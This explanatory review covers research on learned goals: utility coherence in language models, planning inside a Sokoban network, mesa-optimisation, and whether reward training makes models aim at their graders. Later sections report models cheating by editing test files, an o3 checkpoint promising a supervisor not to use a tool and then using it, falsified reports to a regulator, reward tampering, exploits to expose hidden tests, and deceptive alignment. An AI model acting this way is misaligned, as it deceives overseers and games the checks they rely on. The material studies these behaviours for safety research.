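A set of scores may fit the outcomes that researchers chose but fail on slightly different ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the 2025 study and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. For example, versions of an outcome about protecting a forest could differ in how well the forest is protected. The researchers kept 100 of these seven-step ladders after checking that the order of the steps was clear.

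Ajayi and colleagues then compared each step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder. If a model chooses an outcome over a statement, it should choose a better version of that outcome at least as often. They therefore counted a ladder as coherent against a statement only if the share of choices favoring the ladder's outcome never fell from one step to the next.

| Model | Coherent without reasoning | Coherent with reasoning |
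|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The average over 16 model configurations was 59.5%. Coherence did not rise steadily with model size, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. When the models directly compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97% of the time, so they could tell which steps were better.

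A single fall from 50% to 48% makes a ladder fail the criterion, but a model that always rejects the outcome, however good the version, passes. This leniency may have helped Opus 4.6, whose choices changed unusually little from step to step. On a less demanding test, the step on the ladder helped predict held-out choices for about 95% of ladders. The evidence therefore supports a rough ranking of outcomes in recent models, but not the precise ranking that exchange rates require.

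### Offering a model what it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the scoring method on seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They used four groups of outcomes, about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, which supports the original finding that models choose consistently.

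They then tested whether the models would do better work for an outcome they preferred. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

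Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt, to check that the models could improve and that the judges would notice.

| First prompt | Second prompt | First entry judged better |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make a strong effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

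Promising the models an outcome they preferred made no detectable difference to their essays, even when the gap in utility was larger or the models could reason before writing. The models were not already doing their best, because an appeal for effort improved the essays. A promised consequence can also affect the work, because harmful outcomes did. Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them.

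### Consistent choice or a goal

A good fit to scores shows that choices are consistent enough to predict one another. This is informative because cyclic or random choices would fail the test, but it doesn't show why the choices are consistent. Someone who always picked the option that came first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle, and scores would predict every choice, but the person would not be trying to bring about the outcomes they picked. Some utility function fits any behaviour, so the existence of one doesn't explain the consistency either.

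The case for a goal is stronger in the maze agents. To choose an object, an agent has to find its way to it through a maze it has never seen, and it does this repeatedly from different starting points. The agent is steering towards an outcome that, for most of the test objects, nobody had specified. A phrase such as "goes to crosses, and to red things if there is no cross" can therefore describe one or more emergent goals.

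The scores may only summarise behaviour. Brown and Young inferred them from behaviour and did not look for them in the network, so their results don't show that any part of the network computes a value for each object and compares the two. The scores may be like Hopfield's energy, which an analyst can calculate although no unit does. An experimenter could look for a representation of an object's value in the network and edit it, much as Mini and colleagues edited the apparent position of the cheese.

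Mazeika and colleagues trained a linear formula to predict an outcome's utility from the activations of some language models, and it worked better in larger models. The activations therefore contain information about how the model ranks outcomes. But the researchers did not change the activations and observe the effect, so their experiment doesn't establish whether the model uses this information to decide what to do.

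The language models' choices also involved much less steering. Answering "A" does not save a life or deliver a kayak, and the model faces no obstacle in giving that answer. The writing experiment came closer to testing steering, since the model could make the preferred outcome more likely by writing well. The result is evidence against the view that the fitted utilities work as incentives.

That result has a limited scope. A surgeon may care which charity receives a donation but operate no better when their favourite would benefit. Developers likewise train models to do good work regardless of the prize, and a model may not believe the promised prize is real. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models available, and they cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues that found some influence on behaviour. In that study, models' preferences matched their donation advice and the requests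 they refused, but effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Giving donation advice involves choosing between outcomes, so a model's ranking may affect similar decisions without affecting the quality of its other work.

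## A Sokoban player that learned to plan

The maze agents' choices do not show whether the agents compare their options before moving, as a route planner does. Researchers have looked inside a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban to find out whether training alone can produce such comparisons.

### Moves that cannot be undone

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid of floors and walls and pushes boxes onto targets. A typical level in these experiments has four boxes, four targets and an 8×8 playing area. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there.

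The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes onto a target and 10 for completing the level. It loses 1 for each box it pushes off a target and a small amount for each step. Completing a four-box level therefore earns 14 before step penalties, while a level with one permanently trapped box earns at most 3.

An agent that always takes the nearest reward will often trap a box. Suppose one target lies at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing a nearby box onto the first target immediately earns a reward of 1 but seals the corridor. To avoid this, the agent must consider the far end before its first push.

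### A written search and a general-purpose network

MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and video games, plans in the conventional sense. It learns a model of how its actions change the game, but its designers wrote the search that uses this model. The search tries sequences of moves in the model and favours those with the best predicted results.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network with no search procedure and no explicit model of the game. It has three layers, each with a memory laid out as a grid that corresponds to the board. Before every move, the network runs through all three layers three times, with each run called a *tick*. Training adjusted the weights only to increase the reward the network earned.

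The network solved 99% of new levels, while another whose structure imitated a planning algorithm solved 56%. When the researchers increased the number of boxes from four to seven, performance fell by only 3.5%. They also made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the network more time to compute. This improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%.

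Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly, just because it contained no explicit search. But behaviour alone can't rule out that the network only learned a large collection of good habits, although it is hard to explain with habits why the network benefits from extra time.

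### Three conditions for planning

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network of the same design. They required three things of an agent that plans:

1. It forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

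For the first condition, they trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that predict a fact from a network's activations. One kind of probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto a given square. The other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. Either kind could also predict that this would never happen. Each probe used only one layer's 32 activations for that square.

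These probes did far better than similar ones given the board instead of the activations, so the network must have done most of the computation needed to predict the moves. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions for every square as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though often with mistakes.

For the second condition, they watched the arrows change from tick to tick. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. In one level, the first plan sent a box down a corridor, where it would have blocked the agent from reaching another box. A few ticks later, a longer route had replaced that plan. In other levels, two boxes had routes to the same target until one of them switched to a different target.

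Bush and colleagues also changed levels during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network formed a new route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network changed its plan in three of the five examples they show. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching.

These examples come from hand-designed levels, and the network could have changed its plans without predicting their consequences. A test with corridors of different lengths gives better evidence of prediction. Pushing the nearest box onto its target would block the corridor, and the network had to extend a route back from the far end before its plan changed. To solve at least half the levels, it needed no extra steps when the corridor was two squares long, two at ten squares and three at fourteen. If the network were just following a fixed habit of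 avoiding corridors, it would not need more time for longer ones.

### Changing the plan inside the network

For the third condition, Bush and colleagues edited the plan and watched what the agent did. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. Without interference, the agent took the short one.

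A probe assigns weights to the 32 activations for each possible answer, such as "left" or "never". Adding the weights for "never" to a square's activations makes the network represent that square as one the agent will not use. The researchers added these weights along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

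| Layer edited | Long path for the agent | Random control | Long route for the box | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits could also improve the agent's play. In another 200 levels with corridors, the agent always failed unless it had extra time. Adding a direction at the corridor's entrance let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed.

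These edits changed the agent's route, but it still put every box on a target. Editing the cheese-maze network, by contrast, sent the agent to a different place. The Sokoban result is what one would expect if the plan were a means to an end, but it doesn't show how the network represents that end.

Bush and colleagues also examined 50 versions of the network saved during early training. The better the probes worked on a version, the more additional levels it solved when given five extra steps. Many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the edits. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the benefit of extra time appeared within 70 million training steps. The benefit then grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had come to solve more of those without extra time.

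### Channels that hold future moves

Probes can locate a plan without showing how the network builds it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of this process from the weights of a network with the same design. They inspected all 96 channels in its memory and found that 59 held planned moves. They call these *path channels*. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation at a square means a box there will be pushed to the right.

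Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves further ahead. This lets the network store two plans for one square, such as pushing one box down from it now and another box right from it later.

To test their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the path channels' memory from the previous step, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they erased the memory of the 37 other channels, and by 41.3% when they erased that of 37 randomly chosen path channels.

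The network extends its plans using *kernels*, small grids of weights that it applies at every square to combine information from neighbouring squares. Where the "box right" channel has a high activation, one kernel raises that channel's activation one square further to the right, which extends a route forwards from a box. Another raises it one square to the left, which extends a route backwards from a target. Weaker kernels add turns. The kernels therefore contain part of the rules of the game, since a push to the right moves a box one square to the right.

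Walls, targets and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a route from growing through those squares. The same kernels that extend a route can carry a negative value back along it, erasing its last few squares and letting another route replace it.

### One box and two routes

A box can reach its target either by going down and then right, or by going right and then down. Both routes are equally long. In an example that Taufeeque and colleagues trace, the network chooses between them as follows:

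1. On the first tick, activations appear around the box and the target in both the "box down" and "box right" channels, so parts of both routes are already present.
2. Over the next few ticks, the kernels extend the straight sections and add the turns. Negative values stop the routes at the target and at obstacles.
3. On the box's own square, "down" and "right" are about equally strong. Each channel strengthens itself and weakens the other. "Down" strengthens itself slightly more, so its small lead grows until "right" is switched off.
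4. The kernels reinforce the rest of the winning route, down and then right.
5. Other channels copy the route for the agent, shifted by one square because the agent must stand behind the box. The network then reads off the agent's next move.

When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

In a larger level, a route growing backwards from the target reached a junction. It continued straight because the kernels for straight sections are stronger, then turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. A negative value spread back from the second wall and weakened the route as far as the junction. The route then grew along the other branch and reached the box. When the researchers made the values at the second wall positive, the network planned to push the box through that wall.

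They repeated this change in cases from 512 levels where a route had faded next to a negative value. The change kept the route from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. Short-term channels also use negative values to choose between directions, which may explain the lower figure.

Knowing how routes grow also helped the researchers improve the network. It could solve one zigzag level only up to 15×15, because activations faded along long routes. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 raised the limit to 25×25.

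### The mesa-optimiser hypothesis

Six years earlier, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had argued that training might produce a network that is itself an optimiser. They define an optimiser more narrowly than Flint does, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score highly on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

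| Term | Meaning | In the Sokoban case |
|---|---|---|
| Base optimiser | The process that searches for a good network | The training algorithm |
| Base objective | The standard by which it compares networks | The expected total reward |
| Mesa-optimiser | A trained network that itself runs a search | The Sokoban player, if it qualifies |
| Mesa-objective | The standard by which that search compares its options | Perhaps whether a route connects a box to a target |
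| Behavioural objective | What the network's behaviour appears to optimise | Solving levels, usually by short routes |

"Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", so a mesa-optimiser sits one level below the base optimiser. The term refers to the whole network, not a smaller agent inside it. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the idea with evolution, an optimiser that produced human brains, which are also optimisers.

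Programmers write the base objective, but training only finds a mesa-objective that worked well enough in the training environment. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of making the two match *inner alignment*. Making the base objective match what the programmers want is *outer alignment*. The boat that circled for points was a failure of outer alignment. The CoinRun agent resembles a failure of inner alignment, but by this definition it has a mesa-objective only if it searches, and its behaviour doesn't show whether it does.

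The base objective plays no part after training, so a mesa-optimiser in new conditions should keep finding ways to satisfy its mesa-objective, including ways that never occurred in training. This argument assumes that search gives a system a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable, but they acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective.

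### Which parts of a search the network has

Taufeeque and colleagues claim their network shows that mesa-optimisers exist. They list four parts of a search algorithm, and each has a plausible counterpart in the network.

| Part of a search | Counterpart in the network | Difference from a standard search |
|---|---|---|
| A representation of states | Channels for the positions of boxes, targets and the agent, and for planned pushes | The plan is a map of pushes, not a series of future boards |
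| A model of what each action does | The extension kernels, and negative values at obstacles | The researchers identified only part of such a model |
| A rule for what to explore next | Straight sections grow more strongly than turns | Many routes grow at once |
| A value for choosing between plans | The strength of the activations, with the strongest direction winning | The strength does not measure a route's reward |

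The first three are well supported. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four more networks that they trained separately, and the strongest direction won in most of them. However, they studied one game and one kind of network, and they could not explain everything the network did. For example, they don't know what determines when it switches from one box to another, and a small, seemingly irrelevant change to a level sometimes changes its plan.

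The value is the most doubtful part. Every step reduces the reward, so a function that measured expected reward would give a long route a lower value than a short one. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by placing two partly finished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when both were missing two squares, and the shorter route when the longer was missing three and the shorter two.

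The network therefore seems to favour the route that connects first and most strongly. This is normally the shorter one, because routes grow only a few squares per tick. It tends to take short routes because of how the search runs, and no part of the network needs to compute a route's length. A travelling salesman program, by contrast, computes the change in length for every move it considers.

Like the CoinRun agent, the network has a critic. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimate to adjust the weights, but the network does not use it to choose between routes.

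### Picking the highest learned value

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path channels to a *Q function*, which estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a given situation. Some agents, such as the deep Q-network (DQN), learn this function and always take the action with the highest value. If the values for up, down, left and right are 2.1, 3.4, 0.8 and 3.0, the agent goes down. People disagree about whether such an agent is an optimiser.

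It does search a set of options for the highest-scoring one, and the scores are explicit estimates of reward. An agent whose training adjusts its policy directly need not represent reward at all. But comparing four numbers is a very small search. The agent doesn't work out what would follow from each action, because training has already built that information into the values. Hubinger and colleagues' example of an optimiser is TreeQN, an agent that computes its values with a built-in tree search.

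Some people doubt that the distinction matters. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that it can be useful to describe a tree as trying to catch sunlight, whether or not anything in the tree represents sunlight. Likewise, describing a DQN agent as trying to score points may predict its behaviour well. A mesa-objective may even be a worse guide to behaviour in new conditions, if the agent plans with a model that is accurate only for the situations it met in training.

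The best reason to look inside is to help predict when such descriptions will fail. Someone who knows that an agent relies on a learned model can expect mistakes where the model is wrong, which are harder to predict from knowing only that the agent usually scores points. The Sokoban network's behaviour alone suggests a preference for short routes, and the researchers found a case where it takes the long one only because they knew how its routes grow.

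The Sokoban network also has a better claim to be an optimiser than a DQN agent does, because it builds its values during play for the particular level it faces and revises them when a route fails. It easily qualifies if an optimiser only has to choose the highest of four learned values. A stricter definition might require an optimiser to work something out before it acts, and the network's growing and pruning of routes is a good candidate for that process.

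### What would show an objective at work

Whether the network evaluates an objective depends on how explicit an objective must be to count. Bush and colleagues think the search aims to connect boxes to targets. Their evidence comes from levels where they removed the agent, so nothing could move the boxes and no reward was possible. The network still produced routes from boxes to targets, although in some levels the routes later disappeared. This suggests that the search does not depend on estimating the reward a plan would bring.

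The mesa-objective could be whether a route connects a box to a target. Routes start at targets, weaken at obstacles, and tend to survive if they connect. But the network may be more like a Hopfield network, in which no part scores the pattern as a whole.

An experimenter could test this by editing the channels that mark targets so that they mark an ordinary floor square instead. If the network then found routes to that square, went around walls and revised routes that failed, the target channels would be supplying a goal that the rest of the search could work toward wherever it was placed. Finding a number that the network computes for each complete route, and showing that changing this number changes which route it chooses, would be even stronger evidence.

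Even then, the goal would be close to the one the designers specified, since the reward also favours boxes on targets. The main difference found so far is that the value in the path channels leaves out the cost of each step. Although the planning method emerged from training and wasn't programmed, in Sokoban it mostly serves the designers' goal.

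## Whether language models trained by reward come to aim at the grader

The Sokoban network received only the board as input, so it had no way to detect that anyone was rewarding it. A large language model has already been trained on text about reinforcement learning before its reward training begins. It may recognize that a *grader*, usually a program, will score its answer, and it may predict what the grader will reward. Such a model could come to aim at a high score from the grader instead of the task its developers intended.

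### How reward shapes an agent

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that trained agents generally do not try to get reward. In his account, reward changes the computations inside an agent, much as a chisel cuts grooves in wood. He was mainly discussing *policy-gradient* methods, which directly adjust a policy to make rewarded actions more likely.

In one of his examples, a person eats pizza with friends and the taste triggers reward in the brain. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as noticing that the pizza shop is nearby. The person comes to want pizza more, but their desire for reward itself would grow mainly if thoughts about reward had helped lead to the meal.

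The same reasoning applies to a cleaning robot that could press its own reward button. Suppose that putting rubbish in a bin earns 1 and pressing the button would earn 10. If the robot chooses the button with probability p, the simplest policy-gradient rule pushes it towards the button by an average amount proportional to

(10 − 1) · p(1 − p).

This is 2.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0009 when p is 0.0001, because the button affects training only when the robot presses it. Turner accepts that pressing the button early in training would make the robot more likely to press it again. He suggests keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do. By then, a robot that cares about tidiness would have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to care about the button instead.

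Turner also rejects the argument that because training selects for high reward, it must produce agents that want reward. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as going to the red door in Mikulik's maze.

### Algorithms that do optimise reward

The writer Gwern objected that some algorithms plainly do optimise reward, such as a Go program that searches through possible sequences of moves and picks the move with the best predicted result. Turner agrees about programs that choose mostly by searching for an explicit reward, but he does not count AlphaZero among them. AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess, combines search with a network's learned estimates.

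Gwern also argued that a policy-gradient method can produce a policy that tracks reward. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, and the experimenter occasionally swaps which one gives a reward. If the left lever is rewarded at first, a simple network with no inputs learns to pull it and, if training stops, keeps pulling it after a swap. A network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input instead pulls the wrong lever a few times after a swap, gets no reward, and changes levers, even though its weights stay fixed.

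Such a network acts as if it were weighing evidence. Suppose the better lever pays out 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, and the estimated chance that they have swapped starts at 1%. A failure on the lever that had been better is four times as likely if they have swapped, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by four. Those odds rise from 1 to 99 at the start to 64 to 99 after three failures and 256 to 99 after four, when the other lever becomes the better choice.

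How a training algorithm uses reward therefore doesn't determine what the trained policy will pursue. But the network with a memory could see its rewards, and training on swapping levers taught it to respond to them. A language model usually gets no score until it has finished answering, so to aim at the grader it would have to work out in advance which answers the grader will score highly.

Other critics argued that capable models will come to aim at the grader. If a model understands its situation, doing whatever it expects to earn reward should score at least as well as doing the task, and better wherever the grader makes mistakes. Over enough training, gradient descent should favour that policy. One reply is that reward and task completion may coincide early in training, so that the model comes to aim at the task and later avoids situations that would change its aim. This reply is weaker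 for tasks such as coding, where models often find ways to pass a test without solving the problem.

### Reward as a measure of success

*Two Notions of a Goal* takes a position between these. It agrees with Turner that agents typically don't learn to pursue reward itself, but denies that reward only shapes dispositions. It holds that reward is a success metric rather than a target state, and that nobody can explain how agents develop target states without supposing that they optimise some such metric.

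According to the same post, a reward signal can also either determine what is valuable to the agent or merely be evidence of something else the agent values. For example, an agent that reads a thermometer because it wants a warm room gains nothing by holding a match to the thermometer, since that only makes the reading less informative, whereas an agent that wants a high reading has a reason to do it.

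The success-metric view fits an agent that is still learning better than it fits a language model whose weights no longer change. Whether "the agent" optimises reward depends on whether "agent" includes the training algorithm, which uses the reward, or means only the network. Some participants in the dispute therefore avoid saying that "the agent optimises reward" and ask separately what the algorithm optimises and what the network optimises.

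### What Turner still holds

When language models began to cheat on coding tests, many readers asked Turner whether this refuted his 2022 argument. He answered that "reward hacking", the usual name for such cheating, covers two behaviours. In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended way to get a high score, such as writing the expected test results directly into its code. In *reward optimisation*, a model tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that computes it. Turner's argument concerned reward optimisation, and he thinks nearly everything researchers have observed is specification gaming.

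He now separates three claims:

| Claim | Turner's later view |
|---|---|
| Reward is not by definition what a trained agent optimises | Still holds, whatever experiments find |
| In realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals | Still holds, whatever experiments find |
| Systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily optimise the reward signal | Supported so far, but less certain than in 2022 |

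He supports the empirical claim in the bottom row with an experiment in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gradually led a model towards tampering with its own reward function. By his count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

The claim about goals depends partly on whose goals it refers to. The reward in CoinRun expressed its designers' goal but did not describe the goal the agent would pursue. Turner's best example of a reward that does not express its designers' goal is reward shaping, in which designers reward steps they don't value in themselves.

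Turner has withdrawn his 2022 argument that an agent early in training would not think about reward, so training could not reinforce such thoughts. Language models already have the concept of reward at that stage, and they may also have absorbed the idea that clever AI systems always pursue it. He still predicts that standard training will not produce a system that reliably chooses more reward over completing the task and also tries to influence the reward signal.

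### Two aims with the same behaviour

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested for a broader property in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be part of training, an evaluation or a system that monitors the model in use. A model can seek reward in this way without tampering with anything. The boat that circled for points was not a reward-seeker, because it had no notion of a grader.

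While the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers. More varied training levels helped with a similar problem in CoinRun, but variety may not help with a grader, because the grader's judgement determines the reward in every training episode. A reward-seeker that predicts this judgement correctly scores well in every episode, and training favours it if the grader and the developers disagree.

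Models sometimes write about their graders in the reasoning that precedes an answer. On tests designed to elicit this, two checkpoints (saved versions) from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, did so in 30–32% of transcripts. In one hand-picked case, a user asked for an odd number, but a note attached to the request indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model disregarded the user. Such reasoning is hard to interpret because "to get a higher reward" may be a loose way of saying "to do well", and because a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it.

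### Opposite documents for two copies

A more direct test is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes. Researchers can state the grader's preference in the prompt, but models may recognise this as a test. When Højmark and colleagues tried it, one model chose what users preferred because it thought graders would reward this, and another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap.

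They therefore changed beliefs by *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on invented documents written as though some claim were true. For one of their coding experiments, it worked like this:

1. Describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader favours code with list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users favour ordinary loops.
2. Have a language model turn each of the two preferences into about 4,600 documents, such as blog posts, memos and news articles. The documents cover only what the grader and the users prefer, not how AI models behave, so that the model has no behaviour to copy.
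3. Train one copy of the model on these documents.
4. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
5. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning the preferences, and compare how often they use comprehensions.

Three idealised models show how to read the result:

| What the model follows | First copy (grader wants comprehensions) | Second copy (users want comprehensions) | Gap |
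|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| The users | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Its own habit | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The documents must describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that others shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and used comprehensions. Similarly, a model that aimed to help users could adopt the grader's style because it took that style as evidence of what users want.

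Most of the comparisons use log-odds, the scale on which the maze agents' scores predicted their choices. On this scale, a rise from 95% to about 98% counts as much as one from 50% to 73%, which matters because a model that nearly always uses comprehensions has little room to use them more.

### Checking the method on models with known aims

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. For the grader-pleasing version, the gap between the copies was 81 points when the documents set the grader against users.

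On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version measured as slightly favouring the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the version rather than the method, since the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and this version had learned its new aim least well. The explanation is plausible, because the measurements did move towards users compared with the original model. But it also means that comparing two models gives safer evidence than the sign of a single gap.

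### Checkpoints from the training of o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They used three coding style preferences: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors or stopping when one occurs. They compared four parties, the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, in pairs. Testing all six pairs on the three preferences, with two directions for each preference, took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint.

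Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one, whichever party the documents set against it. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any preference they read about. The increase in the grader's gap was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others, including a set of ordinary programming exercises.

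Later checkpoints also mentioned the documents' contents more often in their reasoning, which could have widened the gap without any change in aims. When Højmark and colleagues counted only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly, the gap still grew. But on most tasks they had to exclude nearly all the early checkpoint's answers, so this evidence is weaker than the main result. The gap also grew when they compared answers with reasoning of similar length.

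### A promise to a supervisor

Coding style was useful because nobody had much reason to care about it. Højmark and colleagues wrote a new pair of worlds to test whether honesty could depend on beliefs about the grader in the same way. In one, the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

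The test was a programming task that the model could finish only with a restricted file-editing tool. To get the necessary permissions, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use that tool. The table shows how often each copy made the promise and then broke it.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
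| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint usually did what it believed the grader rewarded, and so went against the leadership's wishes in both worlds. A general preference for honesty or for finishing tasks would not explain this. In a transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, the model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests and that they would fail without the tool, so it should promise not to use the tool and then use it anyway.

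The rates in the table are harder to interpret than the gaps between them. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than it had before reading any documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that all the documents made honesty and promise-keeping more prominent in the model's reasoning, whichever party was said to favour them. At the late checkpoint, the 87% was close to the original rate, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing changed little compared with the large effect of learning that it rewarded honesty. This may be because the late checkpoint already assumed that graders reward finished tasks.

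Chance is unlikely to explain the 78-point gap, although each rate comes from a single fine-tuned model. In an earlier trial, Højmark and colleagues repeated one fine-tuning five times with largely overlapping samples of documents, and the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%. The late checkpoint also showed a much larger gap than the early one in a second honesty test, which gave the model a reason to falsify reports to a regulator.

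The evidence for a trend comes entirely from checkpoints of one training run of one model. Højmark and colleagues chose a run without safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that the public used. Most of the tasks were short. The method also took many attempts to get working, so a small gap in another model might reflect poorly chosen documents rather than a lack of reward-seeking.

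### Models trained to cheat tests

If reward training encourages models to follow graders, rewarding them for cheating might strengthen that tendency. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained two models on programming problems marked by automated tests. Both learned to alter the test files instead of solving the problems. Redwood gave the models to Højmark and colleagues, who ran the same document experiment on them and on the originals.

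| Model | Average shift towards the grader, original | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures cover only comprehensions and loops on the short Python problems. Results for the other styles and tasks are mostly in the same direction, with some exceptions for Kimi K2.5. Moonshot AI developed that model, so documents about OpenAI's grader and leadership may have been less relevant to it. Redwood also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat more thoroughly, which is consistent with its larger shift.

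The documents did not mention altering test files, and a preference for comprehensions has nothing to do with cheating, so learning only to edit tests would not explain the larger shift in coding style. That shift suggests that gpt-oss-120b had learned something more general about doing what graders reward.

### A belief about the grader as a target

The graders described in the documents did not exist, and the models received no reward for writing comprehensions or otherwise following the documents. They were acting on a false belief about reward. The experiment thus supports Turner's distinction between the reward signal and what a model pursues, but it weakens the reassurance that some readers might take from that distinction. A model that is indifferent to the number the training program computes can still put what it believes the grader rewards above what its developers want.

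The results also leave Turner's remaining prediction open. The late checkpoint broke a promise to finish a task, but it did not try to change how its reward was computed. It also never had to choose between finishing a task and getting the reward without finishing it.

Some evidence suggests that models represent their graders internally. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers suppressed the model's representation of a grader during its training tasks. Suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. The experiment resembles the editing of the cheese channels in the maze network. It shows that the representation affected behaviour, whereas a model's remarks about graders might have no effect on what it does.

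A model can also target its grader instead of the task. Højmark and colleagues describe a June 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. This behaviour doesn't show whether the model valued a high score for its own sake.

### Approval as an end or a means

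A model might follow its grader because it values approval in itself, or because approval helps it get something else it wants. For instance, it might seek high scores to keep training from changing its weights, and with them its aims. Hubinger and colleagues included the second possibility in their account of learned optimisers and called it *deceptive alignment*. The document experiment can't distinguish the two, because both kinds of model would follow what they believe the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seekers.

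When a grader's scores no longer affect anything, a model that seeks approval as a means to something else has no reason to please the grader, but a model that values approval itself should still try to. If no grader is present, the second model's aim gives it little guidance, and its behaviour becomes hard to predict.

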